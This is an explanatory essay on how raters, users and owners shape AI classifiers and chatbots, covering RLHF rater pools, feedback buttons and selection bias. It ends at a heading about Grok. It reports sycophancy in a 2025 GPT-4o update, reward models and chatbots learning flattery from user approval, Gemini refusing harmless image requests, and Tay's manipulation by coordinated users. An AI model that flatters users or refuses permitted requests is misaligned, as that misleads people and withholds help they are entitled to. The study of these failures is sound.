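The classifiers in the 2019 studies were small by today's standards. Many newer systems are guard models, which are language models trained to screen messages for harm. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whose three members work for a vendor, Tuteliq, tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, from a simple keyword list to two current guard models. They tested whether each system could rank harmful messages above harmless ones with similar wording about as well as a native-speaking rater could tell them apart. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, it could not. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

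These results concern differences between languages, and for AAE the paper relies on the 2019 figures. The results make it plausible that newer models still misjudge dialects, but they don't show how large the gap for AAE is now. The paper also describes a newer way for raters' judgments to spread. Guard models are claimed to cover as many as 119 languages, but much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English safety data. An English-speaking rater's judgment of an English sentence can therefore help decide what someone may say in a language the rater doesn't speak.

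### How much the classifiers inherited

The evidence on AAE shows that classifiers inherit a link between dialect and offensiveness from labelled data and apply it to people whom no rater ever judged. This happened without a campaign by what Becker calls moral entrepreneurs, and there is no sign that raters meant to penalise a dialect. The nearest equivalent to a moral entrepreneur is the developer, who chose the search terms, wrote the instructions and merged the votes.

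But the classifiers also flagged many AAE tweets that the raters had not, and the unusual selection of tweets may explain much of this. Developers can reduce such false alarms. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. This substantially reduced the classifier's false alarms on AAE tweets and barely affected its detection of hate speech.

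It is therefore hard to say how much of the gap came from the raters. A direct test would be to train two classifiers on the same tweets, one with labels from ordinary raters and one with labels from raters who knew the dialect. Any difference between the classifiers would have to come from the labels. In 2019, Sap and colleagues collected both kinds of label for 1,351 tweets, but they did not report training a classifier on either.

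## The paid raters who train chatbots

Chatbot raters choose between answers instead of labelling posts as toxic. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their raters in some detail. Both got most of their data from a few dozen people but gave those people different jobs.

### Two rater pools from 2022

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train it, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues' *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Applicants took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers. According to Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledged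 that they were "aligning to our preferences" as well as to those of the raters and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts.

Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. They chose core raters who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model. They did not check how often raters agreed with them until afterwards, and did not use the result to select anyone.

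| | OpenAI (InstructGPT) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 40 | About 30 core raters, plus a larger group that mainly tried to provoke harmful answers |
| Recruitment | Upwork (a freelance marketplace) and Scale AI (a data company) | Amazon Mechanical Turk (a site that pays per small task) and Upwork |
| Demographics | Mostly English speakers in the US or Southeast Asia | Of 28 core raters surveyed, 19 were white, one was Black and none was over 54; of 115 others, 94 were white and 10 were Black |
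| Instructions | Detailed, with researchers answering questions in a chat room | Raters' own idea of "helpful" and "harmful", plus written guidance and daily contact on Slack |
| Agreement | 73% between raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |

The two agreement rates measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's raters were better. Both rates still reflect a lot of disagreement, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

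Within each pool, some raters had more influence than others. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 raters produced 80 per cent of the data. Later, the core group contained roughly equal numbers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk raters supplied 80 to 85 per cent of its comparisons each week, giving each of them about four to six times the weight of an Upwork rater. The main reason seems to be that Mechanical Turk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour, a difference unrelated to the quality of the raters' judgment.

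OpenAI's raters each had a lot of influence because there were so few of them. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which comes to about 825 rankings per person if the work was spread evenly. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so an average rater would have supplied between about 5,000 and 30,000 comparisons. To limit some kinds of repetition, the researchers accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer and averaged over the pairs in each ranking, so that a long ranking didn't count for more than a short one.

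To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. This helps preserve minority views. If five in six raters preferred the same answer in every pair, two raters would agree about 72 per cent of the time, close to the rate OpenAI found. About one label in six would then record the minority's choice, whereas a majority vote would remove nearly all of those labels.

The minority mostly loses out later, when the developer optimises the chatbot. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40 per cent a gentle one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the blunt answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the optimum of the usual training objective, the odds of a blunt answer are the starting odds multiplied by exp(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting odds are even and β is 0.1, the chatbot gives the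 blunt answer about 98 per cent of the time, so a modest majority among 40 contractors can determine how it talks to nearly everyone. Real training may stop well short of the optimum.

### Jurors or voters

This matters less if, as Leibo and colleagues suggest, raters work like jurors and apply the company's standard instead of their own. A real jury system is meant to produce the same verdict from any competent jury, so the instructions would matter much more than who the raters are.

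Two of InstructGPT's traits look like effects of the instructions given to its raters. OpenAI told the raters to reward humility, and its researchers suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request might be harmful, and the finished model usually did what it was told. When instructed to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. But OpenAI didn't train a second model with the same raters and different instructions, and its researchers said that the effect of instructions needed more study.

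Raters also make mistakes when judging answers. In its guidance, Anthropic warned them that the model made up web addresses and told them never to reward false statements, but they still often preferred answers with links that didn't work.

Instructions also leave a good deal open. Coyne points out that OpenAI told raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply lists possible causes, including a brain tumour, while others reassure the user or recommend seeing a doctor. Accuracy, reassurance and referral to experts are all reasonable principles, so the rater's choice depends on which one they put first.

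Judges, like raters, have to weigh principles against each other, but judges give reasons, and other courts can correct them. Raters choose a response without explaining why. Buyl and colleagues examined two safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's, and concluded that raters had too much latitude and frequently used it arbitrarily.

So the juror comparison probably holds best for specific instructions that are easy to follow. Where the instructions are vague or conflict, who the raters are matters more. Anthropic's raters were closer to voters than OpenAI's, although the company still told them that the model should be polite and friendly and should never condone illegal behaviour.

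### What happens when the pool changes

Changing the pool of raters should have the largest effect when raters get no rubric. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings without a rubric from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics of their choice, including some chosen because people in their community would disagree about them. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

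The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among participants in the US, Meta's llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b, from the French company Mistral, rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the results varied so much that any of the top ten models could look like a favourite. The ranking also depended on the topic, with one model doing well on controversial subjects and poorly in ordinary conversation, and another doing the opposite.

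The researchers then simulated giving a small panel the power to choose one model for everybody. The procedure was simple:

1. Draw a panel of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a sample representative of the US or UK population, or draw 100 people who are all male, all white or all 45 or older.
2. Pick the model that the panel rated highest on average.
3. See how the wider population, and the groups left off the panel, rated that model.

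Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US sample, panels of men did worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but this average hid worse results for people who were not white.

OpenAI's pool and Anthropic's core group were both in the range where panel size made a difference. Their raters each made thousands of judgments, which shows more precisely what those individuals like but doesn't make up for the people who weren't asked.

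The most popular model in the US sample won only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. That is well above the 25 per cent or so expected by chance in a set of four, but more than half the time, people preferred another model. A perfectly representative panel would have faced the same disagreement.

PRISM's participants were all English speakers who do paid online tasks, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models it tested are now old. The study also compared existing models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model on ratings from a different pool of people.

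For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, "emotional awareness" and three other qualities. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see plenty of objectionable material. The researchers then trained one copy of a model on women's ratings and another on the same number of men's ratings, and did the same for liberals and conservatives and for white and Black raters. They repeated this with seven different starting models. In other runs, they kept the raters the same and changed how they recorded or combined the ratings.

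| Change in training | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 4.9 points higher |
| White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity 4.4 points lower |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity 8.4 points lower |

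The models picked up differences between groups of raters, but the effects were modest. How the researchers combined the ratings had more than twice as much effect on toxicity as the raters' gender. Part of that effect could come from keeping every rating, which gives the model more examples to learn from, though averaging the ratings into one per answer worked nearly as well. Majority voting seems to discard useful information about how strongly people object. Training only on answers where every rater agreed worked worst, reducing toxicity by 4 points, compared with 24 when the researchers kept every rating.

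The result for Black raters is easy to misread. They gave the original answers higher scores for emotional awareness than white raters did, so their ratings probably provided a weaker signal for changing the model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the finished models and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but that doesn't show whether Black users would prefer the model trained on white raters' judgments. Agreement within each group was also low, at 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the Black raters' ratings reflect many different opinions.

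Improving the pool has another limit, because raters can choose only between the answers they see. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, the work behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries. The models' preferences varied much less than the people's. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job that their parents oppose, and both answers say to follow your own wishes. A rater who thinks parents should have the final word can only pick the more respectful of the two. The dataset will then record a preference about tone, and more careful recruitment won't recover the missing view. Zhang and colleagues propose sampling methods that produce more varied answers. Their comparison shows why this is needed, but not how much it would change a trained chatbot.

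### Raters who disagree with themselves

Opinion surveys have long had the problem that people answer questions on which they have no real view. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were. They searched for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs (20 per cent). One participant rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

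That person may have been judging the greeting against the other answers on the screen. One PluriHarms rater's inconsistency is harder to explain. The rater gave a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 for harm, and gave a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, about one rating in six changed by more than 30 points.

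Random slips alone would not do much damage. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A, and all raters mistakenly click the answer they don't prefer 15 per cent of the time, A still gets 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57 per cent of the clicks. A keeps a smaller majority, and collecting more ratings makes the result clearer.

In PluriHarms, though, the less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, giving harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a company can't fix the inconsistency by recruiting a different mix of people.

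The company shouldn't necessarily drop the inconsistent raters. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Their evidence on wording also comes from only seven pairs of prompts, which they matched by similarity, so some raters may have noticed real differences within a pair. Showing raters a few items twice would be a cheaper first step and would at least reveal the inconsistency.

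### Judgments that change over time

A changed answer isn't always a mistake. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in things like years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks.

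When a question was repeated, people gave something other than their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the question. They were more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the considerations were mixed. Some people also changed how they decided. One group, for instance, relied increasingly on whichever factor mattered most to them.

People's choices could have changed because they had thought it over and settled on what they really cared about, or because they were tired of reading about kidney patients. A developer would want to keep the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the clicks look identical. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and would have to ask people for their reasons.

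The changes made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people who were least stable on both of the study's measures than for the most stable. Errors for the unstable group also tended to grow with time after training. A company that collects ratings once and trains on them for years might have a similar problem, though two weeks of hypothetical kidney decisions by laypeople can't show how large it would be for a chatbot. Fewer than a third of the study's 1,410 participants are in the main analysis, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left.

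A representative sample taken in 2022 may therefore no longer represent the views of even the same people. Sampling again would capture changes in opinion, but these would include any that chatbots themselves have caused.

### Expert raters and AI raters

The gaps in disclosure that Lambert describes make it hard to compile a table like the 2022 one for a current chatbot's raters. The 2022 pools are useful examples because they are well documented, but they may be a poor guide to who rates chatbots now.

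One alternative to ordinary crowdworkers is to have experts do the sanctioning. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT raters to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, and a specialist could answer those. A doctor can tell whether a list of possible causes of a user's tiredness is correct. But the doctor has no special authority on whether a chatbot should mention a brain tumour to someone who is already anxious, and training on the doctor's overall preference mixes the two judgments. A company could instead ask the doctor only about accuracy and ask a broader group about tone. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task this way.

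The other alternative is to have an AI model compare the answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human feedback for helpfulness, but for harmlessness they had a model compare answers using written principles. According to Coyne, early studies found that AI feedback worked about as well as human feedback or better, and it is much cheaper.

This moves influence from the raters to whoever writes the principles, usually the company, though Anthropic has also tried principles written by members of the public. The principles still need to be weighed against one another. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the model draws one principle for each comparison and sees each principle many times during training. If every principle is equally likely to come up, a list with three principles about avoiding offence and one about candour gives avoiding offence three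 times the weight. Splitting one principle into two would also change the balance.

The AI rater also has to interpret the principles, and learned what words like "harmful" mean mostly from text that other people wrote for other purposes. Those writers affect the verdicts without knowing it, much as an English-speaking rater can affect moderation in a language they don't speak. Buyl and colleagues compared the choices of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of human raters and found that the models' priorities among principles differed significantly from the humans'.

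The same study also found that a reward model can closely copy human raters' priorities, but that a chatbot trained against it may not end up with them. Finding out whose priorities a chatbot has therefore requires testing the finished chatbot as well as asking who rated its answers.

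## The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT

Paid raters judge whatever answers a company shows them. ChatGPT users can also rate its answers, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the company gets ratings only from those who choose to click. In April 2025 OpenAI started using these clicks in a new way to train GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made several other changes at the same time. It withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter people.

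### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

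In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A second explanation on 2 May gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which score things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory (what the model retains about a user).

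Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company said user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". Memory had also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The buttons were probably one cause among several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores a frank answer 4 points above a flattering one. The thumbs signal adds 2 points to the flattering answer, and two other changes add 1.5 and 1. Any one of these changes alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but together they add 4.5 points, so the flattering answer wins. Removing any one of them would prevent this, so it makes little sense to single one out. A direct test would be to retrain the model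 without the thumbs signal and keep everything else the same, but neither report describes such a test.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it before launch. The company gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

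The A/B test was unlikely to catch this kind of failure because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI had also just added to the training. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups may earn them without giving better answers. There were far fewer testers than users, but the testers were judging whether the model behaved as it should.

The distortion here came from users' approval, whereas in the complaint campaigns against broadcasters and drag performers it came from a few people's disapproval. There is no sign that anyone organised the approval, and many of the people who clicked may just have enjoyed the answers.

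### What a thumbs-up rewards

Other companies have found similar problems. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's researchers trained smaller models to predict when a user would click thumbs-up, and concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

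One reason was that users often gave no rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then clicked thumbs-up on the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognising the type of conversation, whatever the quality of the answer.

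*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot that was trained to earn "Love Reactions" from users and began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", which had earned such reactions before. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent in the most strongly trained version.

More worryingly, people may approve of answers that harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined over 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The share of thumbs-ups was higher than average in conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

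The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's judgments or scripts, which they often seemed to regret. But ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, probably because they didn't yet know they had been misled.

These ratings cover whole conversations and come only from people who chose to rate, so they don't show what users would have thought of a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's own reward models on 360 invented prompts. Selecting answers by that model's scores did not much change the rate of such answers. That is better than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it means the scores offer little protection.

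### Unequal response rates

Very few people click the buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of its roughly 36,000 answers, or 0.6 per cent.

A small sample can still be accurate, but selection bias will distort it if satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, of which 800 satisfy the user and 200 do not. If 1 per cent of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 5 per cent of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company gets 8 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs. Only 44 per cent of the ratings are positive, although 80 per cent of the conversations satisfied the user.

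The bias can also run the other way. If only 400 of the 1,000 users are satisfied, but 5 per cent of them click and only 1 per cent of the dissatisfied users do, the company gets 20 thumbs-ups and 6 thumbs-downs. About 77 per cent of the ratings are then positive, even though most users are dissatisfied.

It is hard to say whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are usually more likely to give feedback. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), people rated an assistant that guides them through recipes and repairs. Their ratings clustered at 1 and 5 out of 5, and most were positive. The clustering suggests that people with strong feelings rate more often. The mostly positive ratings could mean that satisfied users are more likely to rate, or just that there are more of them.

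### Estimating what silent users thought

If a company knows how likely each kind of user is to click, it can correct for the difference. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting, also called inverse-probability weighting, which counts each rating in inverse proportion to its chance of existing:

Estimated share satisfied = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ)

Here N is the number of conversations, and the sum runs over those that got a rating. For each of these, yᵢ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and pᵢ is the probability that a conversation like it gets a rating. In the first example, pᵢ is 0.01 for each of the 8 thumbs-ups, so each counts as 100 conversations. The estimate is therefore 800 out of 1,000, which is correct.

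The correction is fragile with so few ratings, since one extra thumbs-up would raise the estimate by ten percentage points. It also can't represent a group that never clicks. But the main difficulty is finding the click probabilities. The company sees 8 thumbs-ups and 10 thumbs-downs, which could also come from 400 satisfied users clicking at 2 per cent and 600 dissatisfied users clicking at about 1.7 per cent. Those two counts aren't enough to work out both the share of users who were satisfied and the click rate of each group.

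Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to get round this by making assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. The two Cisco researchers group conversations by topic and fit a statistical model in which click rates can vary between topics. They assume satisfied users give a rating about 7 per cent of the time and dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to give one, with some leeway around both figures. They make no such assumption about how many users are satisfied.

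The researchers tested the method in a simulation because the true satisfaction rate is unknown in real feedback. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt, and counted the 62.5 per cent of answers that scored 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory. They then hid most of the scores and simulated clicks, making dissatisfied users more likely to respond. The highest ratio between the two groups' click rates ranged from 1:1 to 30:1. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

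| Highest ratio of click rates | Simple average of ratings | Inverse-propensity weighting | Morandi and Viswanathan's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Inverse-propensity weighting did badly here because the researchers gave it only one click rate for each topic, the rate a company can see in its log. That corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for unhappy users clicking more often than happy ones within a topic. When happy and unhappy users clicked at the same rate within each topic, inverse-propensity weighting was almost exact, and the new method was the worst of the three.

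The new method's estimates were off by 4 to 13 points, but always guessing 50 per cent would have been off by only 12.5, because the true figure was 62.5 per cent at every setting. The method also assumed a 7 per cent click rate for satisfied users, which was the average rate the researchers had used to simulate those clicks. In 50 repetitions at the 10:1 setting, the typical error was about 5 points, which is better than guessing. The method's uncertainty range always included the truth, but it was typically about 40 points wide. A harder test would vary the true share of satisfactory answers and use click rates that the researchers had not chosen.

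The simulation also assumed favourable conditions in other ways. About 17 per cent of conversations got a rating at the 10:1 setting, far more than in the coding assistant, and every simulated click was honest. Even so, the paper usefully points out that the company cannot use the clicks alone to work out what the silent users thought, and needs outside information, such as a survey of randomly chosen users.

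Even a perfect correction for users who don't rate answers might not have prevented the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI would have known how many of all its users liked an answer, but if most of those who gave no rating also enjoyed the flattery, flattering answers would still have scored well.

### Coordinated users

Morandi and Viswanathan leave coordinated feedback as an open problem. An early case was Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in March 2016. Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Tay was supposed to learn more the more people chatted with it. Tay soon began denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. In *Tay*, the BBC quotes the company's explanation, a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

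Tay, which learned from conversation rather than ratings, had the same weakness as a complaint log, because people who put in more effort had more influence. Later research found that small numbers of users could also shift a model through their feedback. A company can't discard every sudden burst of similar ratings, because a real fault in a new version would also produce one.

### Learning from what users write back

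Many more people reply to a chatbot than click its buttons, and a reply often explains what was wrong. Several groups have therefore tried to train models on replies. The method in Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs no ratings and no reward model:

1. The chatbot answers, and the user writes back. For example, someone asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains.
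2. The researchers show the model the original question together with the complaint, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its first answer.
3. They train the model to make the words that became less likely rarer in future, and those that became more likely more common. In this case, "yes" stays and the rest of the sentence goes.

The researchers started with about 20,000 real conversations. Around 6,000 of these ended after a single answer, so they contained no user reply to learn from. Training on the other 14,000 modestly improved results on most tests. For example, one 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent.

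About 70 per cent of these conversations had a reply, whereas only 2 per cent of conversations with the coding assistant got a rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 20,000 conversations are a selected set and not every reply is feedback. Still, learning from replies probably includes many people who never use the buttons.

Learning from replies doesn't give all users equal weight. The 14,000 conversations yielded about 50,000 replies, each counted separately, so people who argue with the chatbot at length count for more. People who got what they wanted and left are missing, as are people who gave up. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that positive feedback was rare in replies and that negative feedback was common later in conversations. A system that learns from replies will therefore get much more feedback about failures, which may at least counteract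 the tendency towards flattery.

The same paper called replies a noisy signal to learn from. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, disagree. They had two models revise answers that real users had criticised. With the criticism in view, the larger model fixed 89 per cent of the problems, compared with 70 per cent without it, and the smaller model 53 per cent compared with 26 per cent. But when only the revision made with the criticism had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred it just 34 to 54 per cent of the time. The judge seemed to put too much weight on style. (An AI model also decided what counted as fixed, and its verdicts on the real conversations agreed only weakly with those of human checkers.)

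This is encouraging evidence that users have knowledge the models lack. However, the researchers kept only English conversations, and they used another AI model to filter out criticisms that shouldn't apply to everyone who asks the same question, which removed about half of them. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. It makes sense not to make every pasta recipe vegan, but the same filter could remove a minority's objection to an insult as if it were a personal preference.

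In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) propose a gentler approach that splits each user's reply into parts and sorts them into three groups. Corrections that any valid answer would need, such as fixing a factual error or meeting a length limit, change the model's default behaviour. Optional preferences, such as a request for an analogy from cooking, train a separate component that learns when to apply them. The system ignores the rest, including unrelated requests. If a user mentioned a bereavement and found the chatbot's joke cruel, their feedback could then change what it says to grieving people without stopping the joke for everyone.

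But the original model does the sorting, so its earlier training, including whatever it learned from paid raters, influences which users can change the default and which are treated as having special tastes.

Replies can also mislead because people are polite. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, paired small models with simulated users and retrained the models every night on attempts that the users seemed to approve of. One version counted polite thanks for a failed attempt as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs did well for two weeks, but performance then declined, partly because few replies passed the check.

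Reading replies more carefully didn't help in a customer service test where customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their request. Of the attempts the model learned from, 80 per cent were failures for which the customer had thanked it. The models were very small and the users were simulated, so the rates may not carry over to ChatGPT. The problem probably does, because users often can't check an answer about medicine or law.

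### How companies use feedback now

Little is publicly known about how much user feedback goes into current chatbots. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. OpenAI did not say in either of its reports that it had stopped training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

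Meta's character chatbots are better documented, at least up to September 2025. The main training signal was comparisons by trained raters. Nie and colleagues used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would keep chatting only to help choose which answers to include in the training data. They became more cautious after people used one version less, even though their reward model had scored its answers higher more than 70 per cent of the time.

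Users still had a lot of influence, because Meta judged each new version by how much they used it in week-long A/B tests. Seven of the eight versions it tested after launch increased engagement. These tests include users who never click a feedback button, which removes much of the selection bias, but heavy users affect the total more than light users. People may also keep talking to a flattering chatbot for the same reason they would give it a thumbs-up.

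Feedback buttons are often poorly designed. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback. Common faults included buttons that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to how users would benefit from responding. Only people who are angry or delighted enough will look for a hidden button, so better design could reduce selection bias before anyone has to correct for it.

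## Owners and governments that correct chatbots: Gemini, Grok and a US order

When GPT-4o began to flatter people, OpenAI first tried to fix it by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. A company's owner, or anyone the owner listens to or has to obey, can have a chatbot corrected this way without involving raters or feedback buttons. In one early case, though, Google took the simpler step of switching a feature off.

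### Gemini's pictures of people

At the start of February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts that about three weeks later, Gemini's pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and its apparent refusals to draw white people caused an outcry. Google paused the generation of all pictures of people on the Thursday of the week the controversial ones went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

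The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Anyone could check two of the objections. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier is plainly wrong as history, and a model that draws one race but refuses another treats them unequally. Google conceded both. Value the Markets' *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* reports that some users also alleged an anti-white bias. Raghavan denied that Google had meant to exclude any group, which nobody outside the company could check. A rule applied too widely would explain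 the pictures, but it is also the more flattering explanation for Google. The mistakes don't show that Google was wrong to want varied football players.

The people who complained had no control over Gemini, but they could embarrass Google because readers could see the problem at a glance. Google could remove the feature at once, and pausing it also stopped pictures nobody had objected to, such as one of someone walking a dog.

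### Musk's complaints about Grok

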